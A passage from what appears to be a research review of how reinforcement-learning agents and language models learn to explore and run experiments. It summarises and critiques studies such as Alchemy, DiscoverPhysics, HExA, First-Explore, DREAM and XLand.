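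### Language models and the choice to measure

Poddar and colleagues also compared their method with Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled a simulated robot by writing short programs. The robot had to find a peg and put it in a hole using only a wrist camera. The trained policy succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%. The researchers conclude that frontier models lack the ability to explore in this way. That seems too strong, because much of Claude's shortfall remained when it had full information and didn't need to search. In that setting, Claude succeeded only about 65% of the time, compared with about 90% for the expert.

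Other robot tests show a similar gap between planning a probe and carrying it out. In *IMBench*, Maurya, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 proposed a correct plan about 94% of the time on tasks with a hidden property, but completed no tasks of this kind when it had to control the robot. None of the trained robot policies they tested could solve a mass-sorting task.

*PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a ready-made tool for weighing objects, which lifts an object and reads the strain on the robot's joints. The task was to find the one empty can among four, two of which were still sealed. A basic version weighed all four cans. Adding a planner that could stop early reduced the average only to 3.75, but also adding a component that ranked the cans by appearance and ruled out the sealed ones reduced it to two. This selectivity came from the designers'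 prompts and components, not from training on reward.

A robot can also skip a test if it remembers the result. In *Try Once, Then Optimal* (2026), robots with a perfect memory of how to handle an object, such as a microwave with a latch, needed 16–30% fewer operations when they encountered it again.

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, came closest to repeating the choice that Denil and colleagues gave their agents. They showed six open vision language models the result of one physics measurement, such as how far a block slid, and asked a question about a new trial. Each model could answer immediately or choose a further test. The problems came in pairs with the same question but different measurements, so a further test was needed in only one of them.

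When they had to reply directly, the models made the same choice in at least 95% of pairs. They changed their choice more often when allowed to reason briefly first, but the best model still got both halves right in only 5.9% of pairs. In 83.5% of the cases where the smallest Qwen model bought a single measurement while the question was still open, it measured a property that the image had already revealed.

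These models requested information they already had, probably because they couldn't tell that it was useless. None of them reached 75% accuracy even when Saha and colleagues supplied every relevant property as a number, and most did little better than guessing when they had to infer a property from the image. They also hadn't been trained on this task, whereas Denil and colleagues' agents had learned the penalty for a wasted poke through reward.

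## Agents that choose interventions to find causes

The agents that poked blocks were trying to measure a property of an object, such as its mass. Finding out what causes what is harder, because an agent that only watches can reach the wrong answer no matter how long it watches.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a town has 100 young and 100 old people. Exercise has no effect on heart health, but young people exercise more and have healthier hearts. The table shows how many people in each group have a healthy heart.

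| | Exercise | Don't exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Old | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Everyone | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

An observer who doesn't know anyone's age sees that 82% of people who exercise have healthy hearts, against 58% of those who don't, and may conclude that exercise protects the heart. If an experimenter made all 200 people exercise, 140 of them (70%) would have healthy hearts. The result would be the same if the experimenter stopped everyone from exercising. Age is a confounder, a common cause of exercise and heart health.

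With $H$ for health, $E$ for exercise and $A$ for age, the observer and the experimenter measure two different things:

$$p(H\mid E=e)=\sum_{A}p(H\mid e,A)\,p(A\mid e)$$

$$p(H\mid \mathrm{do}(E=e))=\sum_{A}p(H\mid e,A)\,p(A)$$

The first formula weights each age group by its share of the people who exercise. The second weights each group by its share of the whole town, because the intervention breaks the link between age and exercise. An observer who has recorded everyone's age can calculate the second quantity without intervening. If age is hidden, intervening is often the only way to find that quantity.

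### Four experiments and a quiz

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the same three variables as their example in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They trained RL²-style recurrent networks on small artificial systems of five variables. Each variable can raise another, lower it or leave it alone, and a variable's value is the sum of the influences on it plus a little noise. One variable is always hidden from the agent, so it can act as a confounder. There are 59,049 such systems. The researchers kept 408 for testing and excluded from training any system that had the same structure as a test system under different labels.

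An episode has five steps. In each of the first four, called the information phase, the agent picks one of the four visible variables, the environment sets it to 5, and the agent sees what happens to the others. In the last step, the quiz, the environment sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as reward. For example, if A raises B and lowers C, setting A to −5 pushes B down to about −5 and C up to about 5, so the agent should pick C. The agent earns no reward during the information phase, but it loses 10 points if it tries to answer early.

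Other agents had the same network and the same quiz but received different data:

- Observational agents saw ordinary values of the variables, whatever they picked.
- Conditional agents saw cases in which the variable they picked happened to be 5. This is like looking up people who exercise a lot.
- Interventional agents saw what happened when the environment set that variable to 5.

The conditional and interventional agents also had counterparts for which the variable was chosen at random.

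Picking at random in the quiz scores −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 scores about 0. The conditional agent beat the best score possible from correlations alone, but only when the quiz variable had causes of its own, which is when setting a variable differs from observing it. The interventional agent did only marginally better than the conditional agent overall, but clearly better when a hidden confounder affected the quiz variable, as the theory predicts.

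The agents that chose their own interventions also scored significantly higher than those that received random ones. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the work, describes the first group as almost at ceiling. Conditional agents benefited only slightly from choosing.

Choosing good interventions may not have required much skill, though. With four visible variables and four steps, a sensible plan is to test each variable once. Random choices often repeat a variable, and they miss the quiz variable in $(3/4)^4$, or 32%, of episodes. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the quiz values are roughly the earlier values with their signs reversed, so an agent that has tested the quiz variable can pick whichever variable was lowest in that test. A fixed routine of testing each variable once and remembering which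 variable was lowest each time would therefore do very well without working out the causal structure.

The advantage over random interventions also held with six variables and with curved relationships. But in the curved version, setting a variable to 5 or −5 pushes its direct effects in the same direction, so a similar routine would still help.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* contrasts reinforcement learning, which pursues external rewards, with causal learning, which psychologists often think of as something people do to understand the world. Dasgupta and colleagues instead treat causal reasoning as a means to do better at some other task. Their experiment can't show whether the agent also came to seek causal knowledge for its own sake, because every episode ended in a quiz, interventions carried no penalty, and the agent had nothing else worth doing in the information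 phase.

### Alchemy

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) sets a harder problem, in which the agent has to experiment while trying to score. The agent has a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent scores by dropping stones into the cauldron.

A game has ten one-minute rounds. The potions' effects and the stones' values stay the same within a game but change between games. The researchers call each set of rules a chemistry, and there are 167,424 possible chemistries. Some principles hold in every game. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who knows this learns about both by testing one.

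The researchers trained two strong agents of the time, IMPALA and VMPO, and compared them with three hand-built players. The random heuristic dips stones in random potions until a stone is worth 15 points. The ideal observer tracks which chemistries are still possible and plans accordingly, and the oracle knows the chemistry from the start.

| Player | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
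| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

The ideal observer scores about 4 points less than the oracle, so a good player loses very little by having to discover the rules. The trained agents do about as well as random dipping.

One possible reason is that the agents had to see and move around in a 3D world. Wang and colleagues therefore made a symbolic version, which describes the stones and potions as numbers and lets agents dip a stone with a single action. VMPO scored 155.4 on it, no better than before, even after a billion training games.

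The agent also had enough information. The researchers calculated which chemistries were still possible given what the agent had seen, and found that its dipping had effectively revealed the rules. But it used about as many potions in the tenth round as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer by the tenth. Its choices also showed no sign that it knew potions come in opposite pairs, so VMPO seems to have uncovered the rules by accident. RL² had similar trouble using the numerical clue in the eleven-armed bandit, although it had learned to give up reward to get the clue.

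Wang and colleagues then gave VMPO various kinds of help to see which would close the gap.

| Help | Symbolic version | 3D version |
|---|---|---|
| The true chemistry as an extra input | Close to the ideal observer | Some improvement |
| The ideal observer's list of possible chemistries | Large improvement | Some improvement |
| Extra training to count the stones and potions of each type | Close to the ideal observer | Large improvement |

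In the 3D version, the first two kinds of help worked much better when the agent also received the symbolic description of the scene. So the agent could plan and carry out the necessary actions once it had both the rules and that description.

The counting result is the most surprising, because the counts follow directly from what the agent can already see. In the symbolic version, learning to count brought the agent close to the ideal observer without any extra information during the test, and helped more than learning to predict the chemistry. This suggests that the agent's main difficulty was building an internal picture of the scene from which it could work out the rules. Kuo and colleagues' predictive training fixed a similar problem in the bandit. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an agent also improved significantly on the symbolic version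 when it learned a model of the game and used it to plan ahead.

Language models have since done better without any training on the game. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested several on a text version of it, with ten games per condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random heuristic, but no model improved significantly during a game. Gemini already did well in the first round, while the others scored low throughout.

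When the researchers prompted the models after each round to summarise what they had seen, all but o4-mini improved as the game went on. The summaries added no new observations, so the models had not fully used what was already in their context. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that combining knowledge over time is harder for these models than choosing informative actions.

### Language models in worlds with unfamiliar physics

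A language model may have already learned much about the system it investigates. To make this knowledge less useful, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. In some, invisible particles pull on visible ones, and in another a force periodically reverses direction.

In each round of experiments, the model decides where to place particles, how fast they should move and when to measure them. It receives slightly noisy measurements and can use a tool to fit a proposed law to the data. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert-written rubric.

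Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed 0.9% and 4.5%. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% and 9.1%.

Wiemann and colleagues also replaced the models' chosen starting positions with random ones, much as Dasgupta and colleagues had replaced their agents' interventions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves, but choosing made little difference for the open models. Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. GPT-5.5's stopped improving after four, although its predictions still became more accurate. The researchers think GPT-5.5 settled on a type of law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it.

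They attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, a model failed to detect a force that changed over time because it took measurements at too few moments. Strong information-seeking should make such gaps less common, although a model can also miss a test because it never generated the hypothesis to be tested.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes HExA, a system meant to make language models better experimenters without changing their weights. One model runs experiments, and another turns the records into short lessons. The most promising lessons go into the prompt for later attempts.

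The tests used 2D physics puzzles in which the model has to place a ball so that it sets off the right chain of events. On one level, the ball drops onto a catapult, which throws a second ball at a target. One lesson for this level is to try the midpoint when a tiny change in the drop point moves the landing point a long way. In one attempt, the first drop threw the second ball past the target, and the next threw it backwards. The model then tried a height halfway between those two drops and solved the puzzle.

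Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of the puzzles on this level without experiments, 11% when it could experiment but kept no lessons, and 83% with HExA. Its average number of steps also fell from 23.1 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 6% of the puzzles on one of the two hardest levels and 0% on the other. With HExA, it solved 100% and 76%.

Chandra and colleagues also measured how much the lessons and the live experiments each helped Claude on these two levels. With the lessons but no feedback from the puzzle, Claude solved 19%, or 45% if it reasoned for longer. It solved 90% when told only whether each attempt had worked and 91% with the full set of experimental tools, so once it had the lessons, simple trial and error was nearly as good as detailed measurement.

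HExA also raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score in two DiscoverPhysics worlds, from 0.58 to 0.92 in one and from 0.52 to 0.85 in the other. These gains are weaker evidence that Claude experimented better, because the lessons came from earlier runs of the same kind of world and may have contained much of the answer. In a more informative test on the puzzles, lessons from easier levels alone raised Claude's success on the catapult from 11% to 44%.

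### What training contributed

Dasgupta and colleagues trained their agents with reward on the task itself, which taught them both to choose experiments and to use the results. Neither DiscoverPhysics nor HExA trained its language models on the task. The models already had knowledge of physics and of how people do experiments, mostly from pretraining on text. Pretraining can provide the latter because agents can learn to experiment by imitation. The models' developers had also trained them further, often with reinforcement learning, and these tests can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the later training.

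The designers largely decided that these agents would experiment. The DiscoverPhysics prompt tells the model that it is an expert physicist and that its goal is to propose experiments and deduce the law. HExA's designers built in the cycle of testing, writing lessons and reusing them. HExA uses a reward only to judge past attempts and rank the lessons.

Researchers can also train a language model's choice of experiments directly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that takes a causal graph and its recent interventions as input, then proposes four candidates for the next intervention. Further training on preferences between outputs adapts these proposals to the system under study. Wiemann and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics considerably, because the models pass many more worlds in five attempts than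 in one. They caution that a model trained this way might get better at their benchmark without getting better at scientific discovery in general.

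## When reward alone produces exploration and when it suppresses it

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned from task reward to choose useful interventions, but the agents trained on Alchemy did about as well as dipping stones in potions at random. Several groups have looked for the cause of this difference by changing the training conditions and checking whether the agent still explores.

### Repetition, memory and credit for later rewards

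Rentschler and Roberts, in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent trained only on task reward will explore under three conditions. Tasks must repeat so that information stays useful, the agent must remember what it found, and training must credit an early action with the rewards of later episodes. They then removed each condition in turn.

The agent was Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict how much reward each action would bring. It took the action with the highest prediction and received no bonus for exploring. In one task it chose among three bandit arms, each of which paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. After every pull there was a one-in-*n* chance that new arms would replace the old ones, so a set lasted *n* pulls on average. The other task was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where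 reaching the goal in *t* steps earned 1/*t* points.

In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an oracle. Memory is the number of tokens the model could take as input. Tokens are the small units that encode its past actions, observations and rewards.

| Average repeats | Memory | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
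| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without repetition or memory. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because total reward depends on both gathering information and using it. When every pull brings new arms, nothing an agent learns can help it, so it scores about 0 on the bandit whether or not it explores. Thompson sampling's score also fell, from 0.614 with 30 repeats to 0.092 with three, although its exploration rule stayed the same. And a model with a 32-token context may fail because it doesn't explore or because it can't retain what it finds.

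Setting the discount factor between episodes to 0 removed the third condition, because training then counted only the current episode's reward. The gridworld score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. In the bandit, where an episode is a single pull, the score barely changed, even though training no longer rewarded gathering information for later pulls.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling by accident. Its reward predictions vary with the details of its context, almost as if it drew them at random from the plausible values. Picking the highest prediction then leads it to try different arms at first and to choose more consistently as evidence accumulates. To check this, they ran the same bandit many times, each time starting the model with a different history of random actions in its context. Its choices did vary early on and became more consistent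 later. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why this happens.

If this explanation is right, the bandit agent tried several arms because its predictions were unstable, and it gained information only as a by-product, which is not exploration in the strict sense. Some of that instability may have come from the random histories in its context.

They think this accidental variety works less well in the gridworld because the value of a long route is harder to predict. Even without credit for later episodes, the agent has a reason to search there, because it must find the goal to score in the current episode. In the gridworld they examined in detail, the agent spent 85% of its steps in the first three episodes on the starting square and one neighbouring square, and only gradually went further. It spent about 9% of its steps in holes at first, but 0.2% from the eighth episode on. In some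 runs the agent never found the goal, while in others it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

The chance to retry seems to matter in ordinary single-task training as well. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes ReMax, a training objective that accounts for possible retries. Agents trained on ReMax without an exploration bonus chose more varied actions than agents trained with a bonus for randomness.

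### When a fixed habit is the right answer

A complete lack of exploration can also be the correct result of training, as Lange and Sprekeler showed with their two-armed bandit. Let $\mu$ be the uncertain arm's mean in a given trial, while the safe arm pays 0. Suppose an agent has $T$ pulls, tests the uncertain arm $n$ times, and then keeps pulling it only if its estimate $\hat\mu$ of the mean is above zero. Its expected total is:

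$$-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\right]$$

Each test loses 1 point on average. The second term is the gain from the remaining pulls, which is largest when good arms are common and easy to recognise.

Without noise, one test reveals the mean exactly. When the mean varies between trials with a standard deviation of 2, that test is worthwhile if at least three pulls remain. The threshold rises to about 12 pulls with a standard deviation of 1, and to about 236 with 0.5, because the uncertain arm is then rarely the better one. Noise also raises the threshold. If the mean and the individual payouts both have a standard deviation of 1, a test is worthwhile only if about 40 or more pulls remain.

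Training can therefore settle on a fixed habit either because exploring would gain the agent little, or because the agent has too little time to find a large gain and benefit from it. Lange and Sprekeler compare these habits to animal instincts, and suggest that some behaviours are hard-wired because an individual could not learn them quickly enough.

In the adaptive networks, the memory settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better. In a network trained in a setting where exploring wasn't worthwhile, the memory ended up in the same state either way, and the network took the safe arm even in trials where the other was better.

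An adaptive network can still account for the time left. In the grid maze, agents that had found a distant high reward kept returning to it, but switched to the nearby low reward when too few steps remained to reach it again. This shows more flexibility than following a fixed route, at least within the trial length used in training. However, the agents received a clock reading as input, so the switch is not evidence that they had inferred the trial length.

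### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Close to the threshold, some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks never explored even though exploring was slightly better. Norman and Clune (2023) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that this can also happen when exploring is much better.

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. It doesn't reliably return to anything good it finds, so exploring reduces its immediate reward with little later gain. Training therefore makes exploration rarer. The agent then makes too few discoveries to learn how to use them, and exploring never becomes worthwhile.

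Their simplest example is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The means of the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards vary around those means. Pulling only the first arm gives a total reward of 50. The best of the other nine has a mean of about 1.49 on average, so an agent that could identify it after testing each of the nine once would get a total of about 135.

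Now suppose the agent is still learning. After its nine tests, it goes to the best arm on a fraction $q$ of the remaining 91 pulls and picks at random on the rest. A random pull pays 0.05 on average, so testing beats the safe arm only if:

$$91\left[1.49q+0.05(1-q)\right]>50$$

This requires $q$ to be above about 0.35. An agent that uses its discoveries less reliably than that gets more reward by never testing anything, so training pushes it toward not testing.

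In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm and scored exactly 50. Its average across all five was 56.1. When Norman and Clune reduced the safe arm's payout from 0.5 to 0, an untrained agent no longer lost anything by trying the other arms, and RL² averaged 117.9, more than twice as much. They tuned RL²'s settings separately for each version, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

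### Training one policy to explore and another to exploit

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy learns to maximize its reward in a single episode, using what the exploring policy has found. The exploring policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploiting policy scores higher, and its own score doesn't count. After training, they test how many exploring episodes to run before switching to exploitation and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

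First-Explore was compared with RL² and two related methods, VariBAD and HyperX, on two further tasks. VariBAD learns an explicit estimate of which task it is in, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training.

In the treasure rooms, the agent moves blindly around a 9 × 9 grid containing eight objects worth between −4 and 2 points. It has ten episodes of nine steps in the same room. An unfamiliar object is worth −1 on average, but a third of them are positive, and those average 1 point. If the agent returns only to good objects, the expected value of trying a new one with $n$ episodes left is:

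$$-1+\frac{n}{3}$$

Exploration therefore pays only if the agent can exploit a good discovery more than three times.

In the ray maze, the agent sees walls and three goals through simulated distance sensors. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and is otherwise worth -1, and the agent can't tell which until it reaches the goal. With four episodes, the best possible average is 0.64.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
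|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither did well even when the first arm gave a reward of 0. In the harder treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In the ray maze, they turned in place and never approached a goal. HyperX moved around while its novelty bonus lasted but learned to keep still as the bonus faded, even with ten times as much training.

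The need to accept an initial loss when exploring explains only part of the gap between First-Explore and the other methods. First-Explore also used a different kind of network and a different learning rule, and it did better even in the versions where exploring lost nothing. Comparing each method's own results across versions is a cleaner test, and RL², VariBAD and HyperX all did far worse when exploration required an initial loss.

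But reward doesn't always suppress this kind of exploration. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, RL² learned to pull the informative arm even though doing so loses points until the network can use the clue. Their entropy bonus probably helped, because it kept the network's choices varied early in training. Lange and Sprekeler used a similar fading bonus and found it important for training their networks.

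Rentschler and Roberts's agent could not fall into the trap in the same way, because it learned from records of random actions and not from its own choices. Its training data always contained plenty of exploration, even if its own policy explored little. Their claim that greedy training produces exploration therefore depends partly on random exploration that the designers supplied.

### Making exploration free

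An earlier remedy keeps a single policy but lets it explore in episodes whose rewards don't count in training. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach in E-RL², a version of RL² with three such episodes followed by two that counted. The network still receives the rewards from the first three episodes as inputs.

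Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid with eight types of tile. Some give a point, some kill the agent, and others are locked, are slippery or restore energy. Colours and controls can change from one world to the next, so the agent has to find out again what everything does. E-RL² reached the highest final score. Ordinary RL² did poorly, and the researchers saw it find one goal square and then stop exploring. In a set of 20 × 20 mazes, E-RL² solved many and RL² only a few.

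The comparison puts RL² at a disadvantage. Stadie and colleagues scored both methods on the fourth and fifth episodes, but RL² had trained to maximise reward over all five. A NeurIPS reviewer of a version titled *The Importance of Sampling in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pointed out that RL² trained on the right objective would be E-RL². The same reviewer warned that an agent might use unscored episodes to prepare the world for later, for example by leaving a bag of gold on the ground, unless each scored episode starts afresh. Good results after unscored episodes are therefore evidence of exploration only if the agent can carry forward only information.

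Free episodes let the agent explore without losing reward, but it has no reason to prefer an informative episode to an uninformative one until it can use the information.

### Learning what is worth knowing first

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020). For example, a robot chef has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

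They illustrate it with a single choice in which one action reveals the task and every other action reveals nothing. At first, the agent earns little reward even after the revealing action, so it learns to rate that action poorly and rarely tries it. In a more general version with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $H$ steps and $|\mathcal{M}|$ tasks, they prove that RL² can need more samples than their method by a factor that grows at least as fast as $|\mathcal{A}|^{H}|\mathcal{M}|$.

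DREAM avoids the circular dependency between learning to explore and learning to exploit by giving the exploiting policy a summary of its task during training. A network produces this summary from the task's identification number, and a penalty on the information in the summary removes whatever the policy doesn't need. For a chef, the summary might keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

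The exploring policy never sees the number. It learns to gather evidence from which another network can reconstruct the summary, and at each step it earns:

$$r_t=\lVert z-g(\tau_t)\rVert^2-\lVert z-g(\tau_{t+1})\rVert^2-c$$

Here $z$ is the summary, $g(\tau_t)$ is its reconstruction from everything seen so far, and $c$ is a small penalty for taking another step. The agent earns reward when an observation brings the reconstruction closer to the summary. On a new task, the exploiting policy uses only the reconstruction.

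In one test, the agent had to reach one of four goals in a grid. Four coloured buses each led close to a different goal, but their destinations changed between tasks. The grid also had grey buses, which never helped. DREAM rode the coloured buses during its exploration episode, ignored the grey ones, and later took the right bus straight to its goal. E-RL² did no better than an agent that never explored.

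When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty on extra information, DREAM spent its exploration finding out where the grey buses go, and its returns dropped. Those destinations are useless information, but the agent sought them when its reward included them. Its selectivity came from how the designers built that reward, so it isn't evidence that agents learn from task reward alone to ignore useless information.

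In a 3D test, the agent had to walk around a barrier, read a sign naming a colour, and collect an object of that colour. It gained a point for the right object and lost a point for the wrong one. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. Agents trained with the other methods avoided the objects, much like the agents that kept still in the treasure rooms.

DREAM also came close to the best possible return in a cooking task, where it checked the contents of each fridge before preparing a recipe, while E-RL²'s returns were 3.8 times lower. DREAM also did well on an unfamiliar arrangement of ingredients, although Liu and colleagues held out only one of 64 arrangements for this test.

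DREAM needs training tasks that recur often enough for their identification numbers to be informative. Norman and Clune doubt that it would work where every training task is unique. *MAMBA* (2024) reports that DREAM's returns stayed negative in a grid of connected rooms where four other methods scored above 100, possibly because DREAM's settings did not suit the task.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards exploration still more directly. Its explorer is rewarded for observations that help to identify the task, and also receives a share of the task reward. To calculate the reward for information, *MetaCURE* compares the prediction errors of two networks, only one of which is given the task. Both predict pure noise equally badly, so noise earns almost no reward. In one region of random noise, the network given the task had an average error of 1.312, but the explorer's average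 reward for information was −0.006. This avoids the noisy-television problem, but the explorer can still be rewarded for finding real but useless facts about the task, such as the exact penalty for a bad action, an example given by Norman and Clune.

### Which explorers count as unprompted

Together, these experiments suggest that exploration needs more than Rentschler and Roberts's three conditions. Under those conditions, something the agent can discover must stay true long enough to be useful, the agent must remember it, and training must connect the discovery with later reward, unless the agent's actions happen to vary enough without that connection. The agent must also encounter enough cases during training in which exploration is followed by good use of the results. Random actions early in training, free episodes, or a separate exploring policy can supply those cases.

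The more the designers do to supply them, the less the agent's exploration is its own discovery.

| Method | What the exploring agent earns reward for | What ends exploration |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | The task, in every episode | The agent's own choices |
| E-RL² | The task, in later episodes only | A number of episodes set in advance |
| First-Explore | Better results from the exploiting policy | A number of episodes chosen after training |
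| DREAM | Information that the exploiting policy needs | The end of the exploration episode |
| MetaCURE | Information about the task, plus some task reward | A number of episodes set in advance |

E-RL² still counts as learned exploration. Its designers set time aside for exploring, but the agent gets no reward for information itself and has to learn what is worth finding out. DREAM and MetaCURE don't count, because they reward their explorers for information, which is a kind of exploration bonus, though better targeted than a novelty bonus. First-Explore falls in between. Its explorer gets no reward for information itself, but the designers gave it the sole job of helping another policy. Stadie and colleagues hoped for future agents that "truly *want* to explore" and are not forced into it by "mathematical trickery in their objectives", which suggests that they did not see even E-RL² as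 having a drive to explore.

These methods also make it harder to interpret an agent that gives up reward for information. First-Explore's explorer will walk into traps to learn where they are, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying a new recipe. Training never penalized the explorer for the reward it lost in traps, so its behavior is not evidence that it would give up something it had learned to value, even though it would seem to an observer to value information above its own score.

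## DeepMind's adaptive agents and exploration across many goals

Most of the agents described so far were trained on tasks with one kind of goal, such as naming the heaviest block, so their exploration could have been a habit tied to that goal. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world, changes the goal from task to task. If an agent trained on many goals still investigates when it meets a new one, its exploration is less likely to be a narrow habit.

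### A world with many goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. In XLand, the agent sees the world from a first-person view and receives a coded description of its goal. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, being near a yellow pyramid or staying out of another player's sight. Episodes last two minutes, and the agent earns reward for every moment its goal holds.

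A program generates the landscapes, object positions and goals. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

Unlike RL², this agent doesn't receive its reward as an input. Training uses reward to update its weights, but within an episode the agent has to judge from what it sees whether it has reached the goal. It also gets only one episode per task, so anything it finds out is useful only in that episode.

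### Three cubes in a room

Stooke and colleagues describe behaviour they call experimentation in a task with three cubes in an open room. The purple cube must be near both the black and the yellow one, but those two must not be near each other. The solution is to place the cubes in a line with purple in the middle.

The agent began by bringing the cubes together. After about 10 seconds it looked at the result, in which the yellow and black cubes were too close together, and started to rearrange the cubes. It kept looking and rearranging until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it found an arrangement that worked by chance. It looked again, then left the cubes where they were.

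This account rests on a single episode that the researchers picked as a case study. They hypothesise that the agent may fall back on experimenting when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind says that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently.

Results from other test tasks give some support to the idea that the agent stops because it registers that its goal is met. Across 30,000 episodes of these tasks, Stooke and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal activity whether its goal currently held, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80% (guessing would give 50%). In the episode with the cubes, however, the agent stopped even though its internal activity and its prediction of future reward did not look like those of an agent that had succeeded.

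It's also unclear whether the agent moved the cubes to learn anything. Moving them is the only way to reach the goal, so an agent that shuffled them at random until the goal was met would look much the same. Another case study, in which the agent had to reach a higher floor without a ramp, is similarly ambiguous. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp. The researchers say it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move objects around when stuck.

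In one task, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. That player's goal, which the agent couldn't see, was to stay near the agent. The agent could have discovered this by moving around and watching how the other player responded, but it didn't, and it never scored. After 30 minutes of further training on the task, it learned to lead the other player to the right place.

Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal partway through each of 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory they wiped when the goal changed, so the old goal didn't interfere with the new one. But the agent that kept its memory also seems to have gained little from the minute it had already spent in that world, perhaps because the goals were so simple.

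### Hidden rules and repeated attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a stronger reason to investigate by adding rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent can see some rules, but others are partly or completely hidden. Some rules use up objects that the agent needs, so combining objects indiscriminately can make the task impossible.

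Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory and tries again, with up to six attempts per task in training. The rules were inspired by Alchemy, where trained agents had at best done only slightly better than random dipping.

The new agent, AdA, follows the same basic plan as RL² but replaces the recurrent network with a Transformer, the design used in modern language models. A Transformer can look up individual moments from its past instead of compressing them into a running summary. AdA's main memory covered 1,800 steps, or about four minutes of play.

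Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The researchers therefore kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward were least accurate, and often trained the agent on them. This resembles a curiosity bonus, but the errors affect only the choice of training tasks, not the agent's reward. The researchers counted only errors from the last attempt at each task, because exploration alone causes errors in early attempts.

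### The wrong pair disappears

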